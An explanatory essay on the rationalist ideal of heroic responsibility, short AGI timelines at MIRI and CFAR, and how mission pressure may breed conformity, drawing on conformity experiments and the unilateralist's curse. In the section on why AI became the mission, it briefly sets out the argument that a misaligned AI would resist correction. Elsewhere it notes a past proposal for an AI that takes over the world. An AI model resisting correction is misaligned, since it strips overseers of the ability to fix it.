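# Heroic responsibility, short AGI deadlines and the pressure to conform

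## What is heroic responsibility, and who believed the deadline was near?

Heroic responsibility is the ideal that a person remains responsible for an outcome whatever happens, even after handing the task to someone else. The phrase comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. Yudkowsky's readers made up much of the early rationalist community, a network of people, many of them around Berkeley, California, who want to reason better and often regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. By 2017, many of those who worked at or near two Berkeley organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI means AI that matches humans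 across most intellectual work. Some former insiders have since said that the sense of mission and the short deadline discouraged people from asking whether the group had the right plan.

### The scene in chapter 75

In chapter 75 of the novel, school bullies have been attacking Hermione's friends. Hermione says that the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and let her take care of it. Harry replies that this is what someone playing the role of a responsible girl would do. He says that even if Hermione tells the teacher, whatever happens afterwards is Hermione's fault, and she cannot excuse herself by pointing to the school rules, the person in charge or her own best efforts. Her job ends when the other girls are safe for good. Editors at LessWrong, the community's main forum, condense the speech to "the responsibility to get the job done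 no matter what", which cannot be shifted on to others.

Ordinary responsibility comes with a role. A nurse who notices a wrong dose and tells the doctor has done what her role requires, and if the doctor ignores her, most people would blame the doctor. On Harry's view, the nurse still has to find out whether the patient got the right dose and, if not, what else she can do. His standard still allows delegation. Hermione would meet it in full if she told McGonagall, watched whether the bullying stopped, and went further if it did not. The speech is easy to read as a case for acting alone, though, because Harry has little faith in adults and prefers to work around them.

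Harry's standard also doesn't specify what the job should be, as a LessWrong writer using the pseudonym Dumbledore's Army argued in *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025). Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden both took on jobs that nobody had assigned them, King leading a national civil rights movement and bin Laden a global jihad. Campaigners for new housing and the neighbours who fight them can hold the ideal with equal sincerity. The writer therefore asks readers to check a determined person's goal before cheering them on. Plans need checking too, because somebody can accept complete responsibility for preventing a catastrophe and still be working on something that will not prevent it.

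The attitude is older than the phrase. LessWrong's index page *Heroic Responsibility* lists forty posts dated from 2008 to 2026, including early Yudkowsky essays such as *Shut up and do the impossible!* By August 2012 Yudkowsky was pointing LessWrong readers to an outside discussion of the idea. In 2017 the forum carried both his long dialogue *Hero Licensing*, on whether people need permission to attempt ambitious things, and *Against responsibility*, a critique by Benjamin Ross Hoffman, who posts as Benquo. So members could criticise the ideal publicly on the forum during the period at issue. This is some evidence against pressure to conform, but criticising a moral ideal on a forum is easier than telling colleagues that their plan will fail.

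### Three overlapping institutions

MIRI is the oldest of the three. Yudkowsky started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that at first aimed to speed up AI development. Within a few years he had decided that a powerful AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to what he called friendly AI, the problem of designing a system whose goals stay good for people. Because its founder had already reversed its strategy once, there is reason to doubt descriptions of that strategy as beyond question. The institute took its present name in 2013 and by 2017 was doing mostly mathematical research.

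LessWrong opened in 2009 and became the home of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on how to think more rationally. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* is based on interviews with ten people associated with groups in and around the rationalist community. Its author, Ozy Brennan, a longtime member, credits the Sequences with bringing the community together. Brennan also finds in them an implicit promise, which Brennan considers false, that whoever learns to think better can join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky kept his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, which gives little support to the picture of a guru demanding obedience.

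CFAR began in 2012 and taught the practical side in workshops lasting several days. Brennan reports that its staff tested most new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and kept those that seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. By the end of 2016, CFAR's leaders had publicly made AI safety central to its purpose.

CFAR had grown out of MIRI's training programmes, the two shared office space in Berkeley, and MIRI met some of its future researchers at CFAR workshops. Staff of both read and wrote on LessWrong, and many people in the wider circle lived together in group houses. A researcher's colleagues could also be her friends, her housemates and the people who would judge her next grant application. If she fell out with the group over strategy, she risked losing friends, housing and funding as well as her job.

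### Why AI, and why so few people

The case for treating AI as the mission runs roughly as follows. A system's capability and its aims are separate, so a very capable system might have no aims that humans would approve of. A system with the wrong aims would have reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from achieving them. If it were also more capable than the people trying to correct it, they would fail, and nobody would get a second attempt. The loss would include everyone alive and all the generations that might have followed.

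People who accept this argument find it hard to give much weight to anything else. Brennan observes that an ordinary career in nursing or fiction can come to look pointless to someone who expects human extinction soon. Mike Blume, who lived in Benton House, the first rationalist group house, told Brennan that he used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the lightcone depended on his getting up and learning to program. The lightcone, a term from physics, is the region of space and time that events here and now can affect. Blume remembers this as a good period of his life, though he doubts that anyone could keep it up forever.

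Around 2017, the usual estimates were that only a hundred or so people worldwide worked on the problem full-time, while far more worked on making AI more capable. In a field that small, one person's effort can seem to make a noticeable difference to humanity's chances. People around MIRI also saw no government department or scientific body that understood the danger, let alone one that was dealing with it. Hermione could at least have argued that it was enough to tell McGonagall, a teacher with the authority to act.

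The deadline made all of this more pressing. Many rationalists, and certainly most AI researchers, did not share the shortest timelines (estimates of the years remaining until AGI). Belief in short timelines was strongest among people at or close to MIRI and CFAR, and the best-known complaint came from Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. Whether the 2017 forecasts were accurate is a separate question from how believing them affected people.

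### Two kinds of social influence

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of group influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to meet others' expectations, where meeting them brings warmth and solidarity and failing to meet them brings the opposite. A textbook chapter, *Influencing and Conforming*, gives an example of each. Passengers who leave a plane and follow the crowd to the baggage carousel assume that the crowd knows the way, so they really do change their minds about where the carousel is. Someone who, to impress her friends, buys shoes she cannot afford may still think the shoes are a waste of money.

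Deutsch and Gerard also ran an experiment that bears on groups with a mission. They gave 101 psychology students at New York University a task that Solomon Asch had devised, in which each student says which of three lines matches a given line after learning the other participants' answers. The right answer was easy to see, but on 12 of every 18 trials the others' answers were unanimously wrong, because they came from the experimenters' accomplices or, in some versions, from a panel of lights that an accomplice controlled. Each student completed two series of 18 trials and so had 24 chances to conform to a wrong answer.

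Students conformed about 7 times on average when they sat face to face with the accomplices, and about 6 times when they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. The experimenters then told another set of students behind partitions that they were one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. In that condition the average rose to about 12.5. Seven of its fifteen students mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the other members, while nobody in the comparison condition did.

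The prize was for accuracy, so every student who copied a wrong answer hurt her group's chances, even though she felt obliged to the group. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the rise to normative influence, which fits the students' sense of obligation, although the prize may also have made students who were unsure of their own judgment rely more on the others' answers. The samples were small, and the students were strangers judging lines for an afternoon, so we can't use the doubling to estimate the size of any effect among researchers who have argued about AI for years. The result does show that sharing a goal and gaining from being right are not enough to make people speak up when others are wrong.

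Students made far fewer of these errors when they first wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper. They averaged fewer than three, whether or not they had to sign the sheet and hand it in. Writing the answer on an erasable pad that nobody else would see helped less.

Deutsch and Gerard also counted a person's expectations of herself as a source of normative influence, with guilt or anxiety as the penalty for falling short. Heroic responsibility is such an expectation, and it operates even when she is alone. In the experiment, the students' commitment to their own judgment protected them from the group's influence. Among people with a mission, the effect could depend on what they expect of themselves. A researcher who expects herself to trust her own judgment will speak up, but she may well keep quiet if she expects herself never to slow the work down.

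### Four reasons why nobody objects

Suppose the director of a small institute presents a plan to ten researchers and nobody objects. An outsider sees agreement but can't tell how it came about.

A researcher may be conforming if she thought a plan was weak, saw nine colleagues nodding, and then changed her mind, or said she had, although nothing in the discussion answered her doubt. Relying on colleagues is not always conformity. If nine competent people each examined the plan separately, their agreement is good evidence and she should move towards their view. But if all nine took their view from the director, she should count their agreement as only one opinion.

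Or it may be self-censorship. She still thinks the plan is weak but doesn't say so, perhaps to avoid an argument or because there seems to be too little time for one. As a result, the director doesn't get information he needed.

With selection, nobody in the group has doubts to suppress, because the people who would have objected never applied or have already left. This can happen without any pressure, since people who think AI risk is overblown seldom apply to work on it. But if those who left did so because their objections were unwelcome, the selection was partly due to pressure.

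Finally, the ten may honestly agree because they have read the same arguments and watched the same AI systems improve. In that case, each would have reached the same conclusion alone.

Real groups mix all four, and a test that detects one can miss the others. A secret ballot would reveal silent doubters, but it would miss a researcher who has persuaded herself to agree, and it would not include the people who left. Telling selection from honest agreement would require knowing what the ten believed before they arrived and what equally well-informed people outside the institute believe now.

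The circle around MIRI and CFAR is accused of conformity, which seems strange given Harry's view of responsibility. According to Harry, someone else being in charge is no excuse. Anyone who took that seriously about AI had a duty to ask whether MIRI's plan would work, since on Harry's terms a failure would be her fault as much as the director's. Brennan suggests one way conformity could happen anyway. A person who has concluded that society's experts are wrong, and who doubts that she can do better herself, starts looking for "someone even more right". The question is whether an ideal of defying authority, combined with a mission and a deadline, did lead people to defer to a new authority, and if so, how.

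## How could an ideal of defying authority make people conform?

In principle, heroic responsibility should make a group argue more. Suppose one of the ten researchers listening to their director's plan can see why it will fail. If she emails the director and he disagrees, by Harry's standard she can't return to her own work with a clear conscience. She has to go back with a better argument, find a colleague the director listens to, or test the weak point herself.

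People who admire the ideal usually have somebody like E. D. Morel in mind. As a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company in the 1890s, Morel noticed that its ships took guns to the Congo and came back full of rubber. It was not his job to look into this, but he worked out that the rubber came from forced labour, left the company, and campaigned for years against the regime that ran the trade. Yudkowsky has given a more everyday example from his own life. He judged that the light boxes sold for seasonal depression were too weak, so he ordered a lot of bulbs to build his partner an artificial sky. He doubted that he would have bothered without his "strange concept of responsibility".

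People can reason from the ideal to keeping quiet in at least four ways. Each adds a premise that Harry never states, so a group can hold the ideal and still avoid all four. Without such reasoning, a group that preached the ideal would have more open disagreement about strategy than an ordinary office.

### When any delay looks lethal

Suppose a researcher believes that a late start could kill everyone, that very little time is left, and that arguing about strategy uses up working time. It seems to follow that anyone who starts such an argument is causing deaths, which by Harry's rule are that person's fault.

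An example with invented numbers shows where this goes wrong. Suppose each week's delay adds one in a million to the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. An objection that takes up a week then leads to 8,000 deaths on average (8 billion × 0.000001). Suppose also that the objection has a 1% chance of correcting an error in the plan, and that correcting it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Speaking up would then save 80,000 lives on average (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.001), ten times the number lost to the delay. It would be worth the week as long as the chance of correcting the error was better than one in a thousand.

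The 8 billion appears on both sides, so it cancels. Counting all future generations multiplies both figures by the same amount, so the ratio is still ten to one. The size of the stakes is therefore not, by itself, a reason to keep quiet. There would be a reason if a week's delay added more than ten in a million to the risk, because this objection would then lose more lives than it saved. But most objections take much less than a week. At forty working hours a week, an hour's discussion in the original example means 200 expected deaths.

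The researcher may still say nothing, because the harm from speaking up is much easier to see than the benefit. Everybody notices the lost week and knows who caused it. The benefit is a small chance of making a catastrophe slightly less likely, and even if she succeeds, nobody will be able to identify the people she saved. People also tend to feel guiltier about harm they cause than about harm they allow, so she may feel worse about causing a delay by speaking than about leaving a risk in place by staying silent.

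Harry's standard rules out that last distinction, because he would hold her responsible for the 80,000 as well as the 8,000. The ideal can lead her to stay silent in this way only if she applies it to what she says and forgets that it also covers what she leaves unsaid.

### Serving a hero

Someone can also accept the mission and decide that she is not the person to carry it out. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a Canadian nurse who posted on LessWrong as Swimmer963, described this in *The Importance of Sidekicks* (2015), also known as *I Am Samwise*. She had often felt odd among rationalists because she wasn't ambitious. At a CFAR session in 2014, people discussed having an "aura of destiny", which meant roughly seeing yourself as you would be in 25 years, after you had saved the world. This didn't suit her at all. A friend suggested that she could be like Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*, who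 is competent and loyal and the reason that Frodo, the hero, succeeds.

Dixon-Luinenburg recognised herself immediately. If someone convinced her that their work was valuable and that they were the right person to do it, she would stick by them "whatever it takes". The implied argument is that the world needs saving and I can't save it myself, but somebody else perhaps can, so I do my share by making sure they succeed.

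Her version allows hard questions, but most of them come at the beginning, when she is choosing whom to follow. After that, doubting the strategy can feel disloyal. It also means setting her judgment against that of someone she chose partly because she trusted their judgment more than her own.

Her friends saw this problem. Sarah Constantin, another writer in the community, pointed out that Sam stands up to Frodo and makes sure the mission succeeds even when Frodo is getting it wrong. A friend called Brienne, who had found a hero of her own, said that taking over his role would be "a personal tragedy", although a triumph for the world if it happened because she had surpassed him or found that he was fundamentally wrong. Brienne was clear that the triumph mattered more. But a person who would lose that much by discovering her hero's mistake has a reason not to look for it.

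*The Importance of Sidekicks* is poor evidence that the community wanted obedient followers. Dixon-Luinenburg wrote it because people kept telling her to be more ambitious, and she had thought of leaving over it. Yudkowsky replied that he endorsed the sidekick ideal and that "you need a lot of nonheroes per hero". He also apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes.

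So she felt pressure to lead. That pressure could still produce followers, because most people who measure themselves against a world-saving hero will conclude that they fall short. Many readers told her that they recognised themselves in Samwise. Brennan describes much the same step in people who look for somebody "even more right" than themselves, except that they defer to that person about what to believe rather than follow out of loyalty.

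### From responsibility to control

Hoffman's *Against responsibility*, published on 31 March 2017, is mainly about effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them were also rationalists. In Hoffman's account, effective altruists each believed they were personally responsible for everything that happens. He argues that people try to control what they are responsible for, so a person who feels responsible for everything will try to control everything. If she meets somebody who seems better suited to running things, then by the same reasoning, she should hand over as much as she can to that person.

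Hoffman gives the example of two donors. Alice gives her money to a charity for rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives his to a charity that fights malaria. If you could make one of them richer, you would choose Bob. Hoffman asks why this should change if you are Bob. You have already given up the right to spend your own money as you please when somebody else needs it more, so you have no principled reason to respect Alice's right to spend hers. You would let her choose only as an indulgence, or because she would otherwise refuse to follow you.

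In an institute, this attitude would affect who knows what. Hoffman expects a person who wants control to tell others simplified stories that will make them act well, and to withhold information they might misuse. Even if nobody forbade questions, that person's colleagues would then be in a bad position to judge the plan. When they did object, it would often be to something the person had already dealt with in private, and the person could take this as proof that consulting them wastes time.

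He also suggests that would-be leaders and followers need each other. Some people make bids for power, while others are so overwhelmed by having to weigh the consequences of every act that only someone with authority can relieve them, by telling them what to do and how much is enough. Their wish for instructions makes the leaders look necessary.

Hoffman thinks part of the problem is double-counting. In the invented example, a lost week means 8,000 more expected deaths. If each of the ten researchers takes full blame for that week, together they take the blame for 80,000 deaths, and each may do ten times as much as is reasonable to prevent the delay.

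The weakest step in the argument is from responsibility to control. A mother who feels wholly responsible for her sick child's recovery doesn't try to take over from the surgeon, because the child would be worse off if she did. Anyone who wants a good outcome should want well-informed colleagues who can act on their own judgment. Hoffman partly concedes this when he writes that withholding information makes sense only if you believe, in effect, that nobody else can be responsible for anything.

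The control-seeker therefore needs a rarity narrative, the belief that her group or its leader is almost uniquely able to do what is needed. Such a narrative could be easy to believe in a community that saw only a hundred or so people working on the most important problem in the world. But members have also challenged it. *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for the rationalists' winter solstice gathering, admires people who hold themselves responsible for failure but asks whether somebody really has to.

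Deference can also be reasonable. A reader who commented on Hoffman's essay was happy to let GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, tell her where to give, because it spent far more time on the question than she could, it was open about its past failures, and other people checked its work in detail. A researcher loses very little by deferring to a director who meets the same conditions. Hoffman also said he was "very much not sure" he was right. He was generalising from the people around him, and he doesn't describe anyone who had an objection to a plan and held it back.

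### When doubting feels like doing harm

Scrupulosity is a persistent, excessive fear of having done moral harm. A scrupulous person who believes that whatever happens is always her fault can feel guilty about anything, including her doubts. She reasons that a doubt may be mistaken, and that she would be to blame if voicing it slowed the work or discouraged someone who was doing well. Keeping it to herself seems safer. After a while, even having the doubt may seem wrong, because a doubter works less hard.

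The same fear could push her the other way. A researcher who dreads being at fault might worry about flaws she failed to mention and become a persistent critic. Her response probably depends on how her colleagues react. If they thank her for raising problems, staying silent will feel dangerous, but if they seem impatient, she will feel that speaking up did harm. Deferring to a leader who assures her that the plan is sound also relieves her fear, and she can defer again whenever the fear returns.

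Harry's wording makes it hard to set a limit on responsibility. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2025, one commenter described a friend who threatened suicide and told him it would be his fault for not helping enough. He called heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in that situation. He got out of the friendship only by deciding that he was not ultimately responsible, and he wondered whether he would have left sooner if he had never heard of the idea.

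Another reader asked whether responsibility still counts as heroic when someone else pushes it onto you. He replied that Harry allows no excuses, so a friend's manipulation can't be one either. Others in the discussion thought people choose which problems to take on and may decline. An employee who hears every day that the world depends on her work could find it hard to tell whether she chose the burden. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, later reported that her own sense of responsibility had grown.

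### The nurse's question

The community had argued about much of this in public three years before the period at issue. On 29 October 2014 Dixon-Luinenburg, posting as Swimmer963, started a discussion of heroic responsibility that drew 216 comments, according to LessWrong's index page. She worked in intensive care and was unsure whether the ideal belonged there. She quoted Harry's speech alongside a passage by Scott Alexander, a blogger and doctor, about his time as a hospital intern. The passage describes a patient who gets a scan, a diagnosis and a drug from a chain of specialists, technicians and nurses. None of them understands more than a fragment of the case, but somehow the patient improves.

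Dixon-Luinenburg expected that if she told the other nurses on her unit about heroic responsibility, they would think she had a low opinion of them, and that any who took it up might burn out. She decided not to tell them, but it bothered her that a value she accepted for herself could be bad for competent people who cared about their patients. She also thought heroic responsibility would probably lead her to leave nursing.

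Several commenters shared her worry about teams. One predicted that if average people adopted the ideal, they would get in one another's way and 99% of them would quit within a year. Another thought it would destroy accountability, because if Alice made a mistake, Bob, Carol and Dan would all be to blame for not stopping her, and soon nobody in particular would be to blame.

The longest exchange was between the commenters RobinZ and wedrifid. RobinZ, who had an anxiety disorder, argued that anxious people hear Harry's speech as an order to blame themselves for everything, which doesn't help them decide what to do. He preferred subsidiarity, the principle that the person best placed to deal with a problem is responsible for it first, and that others should support her and step in only if she can't do the job. On that principle, Harry should have started with McGonagall and gone further only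 if she failed.

But wedrifid answered that the plan was an excellent example of heroic responsibility. The ideal tells you to use whatever will work, and institutions, norms and powerful people are all useful. He too had an anxious temperament, but he had drawn the opposite lesson from it. He thought taking on too much was just another way of being irresponsible.

Wedrifid's reading of what Harry says is hard to fault, but RobinZ was asking how the words affect people who hear them. "You've got to get the job done no matter what" sounds like an instruction to do it yourself and to try harder. He thought that people who fail to act in a crisis rarely lack a sense of responsibility. More often they haven't realised that the system they rely on is failing, or they don't know what else to do. Similarly, a researcher working on strategy can feel entirely responsible for the outcome and not realise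 that the plan is bad, and feeling more responsible won't help her notice.

Another defender of the ideal in the same discussion wrote that if interrupting the human machine you belong to really would do more harm than good, then your heroic responsibility is to "shut up and watch others make horrible mistakes". He meant this as a call for humility, and added that people should make very sure they are right before they defy their assigned duties. This is only one comment, about workplaces in general, but it shows that someone who accepted the ideal could derive a duty of silence directly from it. That duty depends on an estimate of harm, which an employee will often get wrong if they see the harm of interrupting more clearly than the benefit.

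### Wei Dai's reassessment

In 2025 Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime LessWrong contributor, returned to the question "in light of subsequent events". He complained that the ideal makes people defy authority too much. He built on another member's point that if many people feel heroically responsible for their own values, a few with destructive values can ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Wei Dai thought the same was true of people with good values but biased beliefs.

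He believed heroic responsibility, or something very like it, was contributing to the race between AI companies to build superintelligence, with each company telling itself that it was saving the world. It also seemed to justify Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in resisting the board's attempt to dismiss him in 2023, if Altman thought the board was obstructing the mission. Boards, courts and rules of informed consent exist because people are bad at noticing their own biases. An ideal that lets you ignore them to get the job done weakens them and makes it harder for anyone else to object when you do.

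One commenter replied that the heads of AI companies were after influence, which is different from taking responsibility. The commenter said that a person moved by responsibility sticks with a problem when the rewards are elsewhere and gives up money or prestige for ethical reasons, while a person who wants power goes wherever the rewards are. Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell the two apart and whether it made much difference in the end. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase "heroic responsibility", had once proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe.

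Another defence, from a commenter, was that Wei Dai had misunderstood the ideal. Yudkowsky has written at length about keeping to ethical rules even when the stakes are enormous, and a character in his later fiction refuses to break his rules even if the alternative is failure. On this reading, heroic responsibility means getting the job done without lying, cheating or fooling oneself, which rules out entering a reckless race. The commenter added that no special philosophy is needed to explain why a chief executive fights to keep his job.

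A third participant, Ryan, accepted some of the worry and proposed a rule to address it: people should avoid any action that some notable group would consider very harmful on balance. Wei Dai thought this was risky because the rule was untested, whereas boards and the separation of powers had a track record.

The defenders are right about what Yudkowsky asks for. But Wei Dai objects to spreading an idea that people will predictably misuse, and his objection doesn't depend much on whether they misread it. Neither side offered evidence that the phrase had changed what anybody at an AI company did. Hoffman had raised a version of the misuse problem in 2017, when he warned that anyone can claim to be acquiring power for the greater good.

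Wei Dai charges that the ideal makes people too defiant, but it could also make them conform. The staff of an institute can ignore outside experts, regulators and public opinion while deferring completely to their director. Believing that the outside world has failed may even make them more dependent on him, since they have fewer people to check his judgment against.

### Why many heroes may need some conformity

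There is also an argument that a community of would-be heroes ought to conform more. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member could launch something that would affect all the others, and every member cares only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues show that if each member acts on her own judgment, somebody will go ahead more often than is best. They had circulated this argument as a working paper in 2013, four years before the period at issue.

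Suppose that five scientists could each release a new technology that is too dangerous to release. Each judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that somebody releases it is 41%. With twenty scientists it is 88%. None of them is selfish or especially careless, but the one who most overestimates the technology's safety makes the decision for all of them. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to an auction, in which the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

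The unilateralist's curse is a problem for Harry's ideal of a hero who steps in when nobody else will. If several competent people with the same goals could have acted and chose not to, their restraint is evidence that acting is a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone than their own judgment suggests. Members of the group can apply it by talking and pooling their reasons. If they can't talk, each can adjust their own estimate to allow for the likelihood that whoever acts is the one who is wrong. They can also defer to whatever person or rule has the authority to decide.

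Historical support for the principle is mixed, as its authors concede in a passage that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes against them. Morel would not have exposed anything if he had waited for his colleagues at the shipping company to agree with him. People may also conform enough already. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the possibility that our unthinking habit of going along with others corrects for the curse, in which case adding a deliberate rule would make little sense. Deutsch and Gerard's students copied answers they could see were wrong, which makes it plausible that people conform plenty without such a rule.

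The curse applies to things that one person can do alone and the others can't easily undo, such as releasing a dangerous technology. It doesn't apply to telling a director that his plan won't work, because he and the other nine researchers can listen to the objection and reject it. The curse gives a researcher a reason not to sabotage the plan or publish something hazardous on her own authority, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep her doubts to herself.

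It even gives her a reason to voice them. Suppose the five scientists agree to release the technology only if a majority thinks it safe. As long as each judges for herself, the chance of a wrong release drops from 41% to just under 1%. If four of them copy the fifth, it rises to 10%, because the group is relying on one judgment.

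## When does a near deadline justify ending debate about strategy?

Telling a director that his plan has a flaw takes an hour, but finding out whether a group's whole strategy is right can take months, during which other work slows or stops. Urgency is sometimes a good reason to stop arguing, as it is for firefighters at a burning house. But the people around MIRI who expected AGI soon were thinking in years. Whether a deadline that far away justifies ending debate depends partly on how long the debate would take and how much other work it would delay.

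### When a review pays for itself

Take a group with *T* months left before AGI. Its plan is right with probability *p*, and work on a wrong plan achieves nothing. The group could stop for *c* months and review its strategy. If the plan is wrong, the review finds a right one with probability *r*. If the plan is right, the group keeps it. The chance of having a right plan after the review is therefore

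*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If progress is proportional to the time spent on a right plan, carrying on yields *pT* months of useful work on average, and reviewing yields *q*(*T* − *c*). The review pays when *q*(*T* − *c*) is greater than *pT*, which is the same as

*T* > *qc* / (*q* − *p*)

The table uses invented figures: a review takes three months and has a 40% chance of replacing a wrong plan with a right one.

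| Chance that the plan is right | Chance after a review | Review if more than this much time remains |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | about 6 months |
| 50% | 70% | about 10 months |
| 70% | 82% | about 20 months |
| 90% | 94% | about 70 months |

So a deadline can justify ending debate, and a confident group can reasonably end it years before a doubtful one. But a group's confidence doesn't justify discouraging objections if the group became confident by discouraging them. Ten researchers might be 90% sure of the plan because they have all copied the director, when its real chance of being right is 50%. They will then think a review is worthwhile only if the deadline is nearly six years away, when less than one year would be enough.

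Wrongly skipping the review can also lose a group far more work than wrongly holding it. With five years left, a group whose plan really has a 90% chance of being right does slightly better to skip the review, but it loses less than half a month of useful work on average by holding one. If the plan's real chance is 50%, the group loses about ten months by skipping the review.

The model allows only one review. If the 90% group holds one and finds nothing better, it should become about 94% sure, and a second review of the same quality would be worthwhile only with more than 115 months left. That is a fair argument against reopening the question every year. A review can also lead a group to abandon a good plan. If that happened just 5% of the time, the 90% group would lose more right plans than it gained, so it shouldn't hold a review however much time it had. The 30% group would hardly be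 affected.

Progress isn't always proportional to time, either. If a plan takes 24 months to carry out and the group has 25, a three-month review leaves too little time to finish it. With 30 months, the group could do the same review and still finish the plan.

The most useful change is to drop the assumption that everybody stops work. If one researcher in ten spends the three months on the review while the other nine carry on, the 90% group needs only about 10 months left instead of 70. An institute that really is short of time can still ask one person to look for flaws in the plan.

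### Emergencies with a poor map

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, reached a similar conclusion by informal argument. People had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Salamon, 2022), she replied that what to sacrifice depends on how long the emergency will last and how well you know what to do about it.

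Skipping a night's sleep may make sense with five hours left, but with a year left you will get more done if you sleep. If you will lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, you know exactly what you need, and long hours in a job that dulls your mind may be worth it. But when you don't understand the problem accurately, you don't know which abilities you will need, so friendships, curiosity and a range of skills are more likely to help than whatever you would get by giving them up.

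Salamon said she would not be surprised if the period of greatest danger was a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Her advice depended less on those dates than on her view that nobody understood well how to make AI safe. In the model, a group with a poor understanding of the problem has a low *p*, so it should be willing to review its strategy until quite close to the deadline.

Salamon was writing mainly about burnout, but her reply to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also bears on strategy. Shlegeris thought a lot of burnout might be worth accepting, because some people are good enough to hire only if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week. Salamon agreed that this would make sense if only a single engineering project and the next year or two mattered. But she thought the field was still confused and needed people who would notice when their project had stopped making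 sense and change course, even if they lost face. She also thought that when people talk about each other as labour to use up, they come to feel that they shouldn't question the accepted story.

A friend of hers complained after attending a gathering of prominent effective altruists. The friend said it was like being asked which of thirty organisations you worked for and then hearing people talk shop about the details, when everyone agreed that none of the organisations had more than a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Together they would have at most a 3% chance, and by the friend's account, almost nobody there was interested in the other 97%.

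Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, liked the post but felt that it pushed people in one direction. He argued that stopping AI from killing everyone is part of achieving ordinary goals, because parents want their children to live. He also thought many people needed roughly the opposite advice, that they were asking too little of themselves and could do hard things without breaking down.

Salamon answered that she wasn't looking for a balance between work and rest. Weighing trade-offs makes sense when you understand the situation well enough, and she thought people didn't. She thought many people believed they ought to believe in a safety plan, sometimes because they wanted a job at the organisation behind it, without really expecting the plan to work.

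Salamon then described how, in about 2016, she badly wanted to try for a child but decided to wait, because she thought AGI might be near and that she could help. She consulted everyone she knew who might have some insight, and most of them thought her reasoning was sound, both then and a few years later. She ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything. Bensinger said this moved him towards her view about having children. This is one person's account, and Salamon found the cause hard to see directly. Still, she had made the decision carefully, and consulting colleagues who shared her deadline had not alerted her to the risk.

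A commenter called steven0461 asked for a step-by-step argument that an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles does more about AI risk than an hour spent thinking about it. Salamon didn't reply to him in the thread. In her answer to Shlegeris, she suggested a possible step, that people with some slack notice more, but gave no evidence of how much more. So steven0461 has a point about hobbies, but he has given no reason to cut down on debate about strategy, since asking whether the plan will work is a way of thinking about AI risk.

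Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, later reviewed the post and admitted that he is drawn to emergencies, where "all the moves are forced moves". When there is a fire, he just puts it out, with no uncertainty or awkwardness. People who feel this way may call a situation an emergency partly because it spares them hard choices, and they won't welcome being told by a colleague that they still have some. In a passage she cut from the post, Salamon wrote that people pass on urgent messages before they have thought them through. An alarm that comes with instructions therefore deserves extra checking.

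### Which work belongs early

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) which kinds of work against threats to humanity's survival people should do first and which they should leave until later.

Ord argued that specific research often goes better later, because it is hard to tell far in advance what will be needed. Somebody who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may discover that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Other work is worth more the sooner it happens. Training pays off over the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work by other people. Changing course also helps more when you do it early, because you spend less time going the wrong way. Some research has to go through many stages in order, which is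 also a reason to start early, though Ord was least sure of this reason.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. Those guesses assumed there were still 25 to 35 years left. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers.

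Questioning strategy is what Ord calls course setting, so it belongs near the beginning. The review model also supports an early review. A group that is 50% sure of its plan and has ten years left gains about 22 months of useful work, on average, by reviewing now, compared with about 10 months if it waits five years. A later review could be better informed, but it would have to be much better to make up the difference.

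A shorter deadline changes some of Ord's advice. Direct research should start sooner, because recruits have less time to make up for the effort of training them and the danger is close enough to understand better. A group that cut its forecast from thirty years to ten would have had good reason to move people from recruitment to research. But the value of that research depends on its direction, so the group would also have had good reason to keep debating whether the direction was right.

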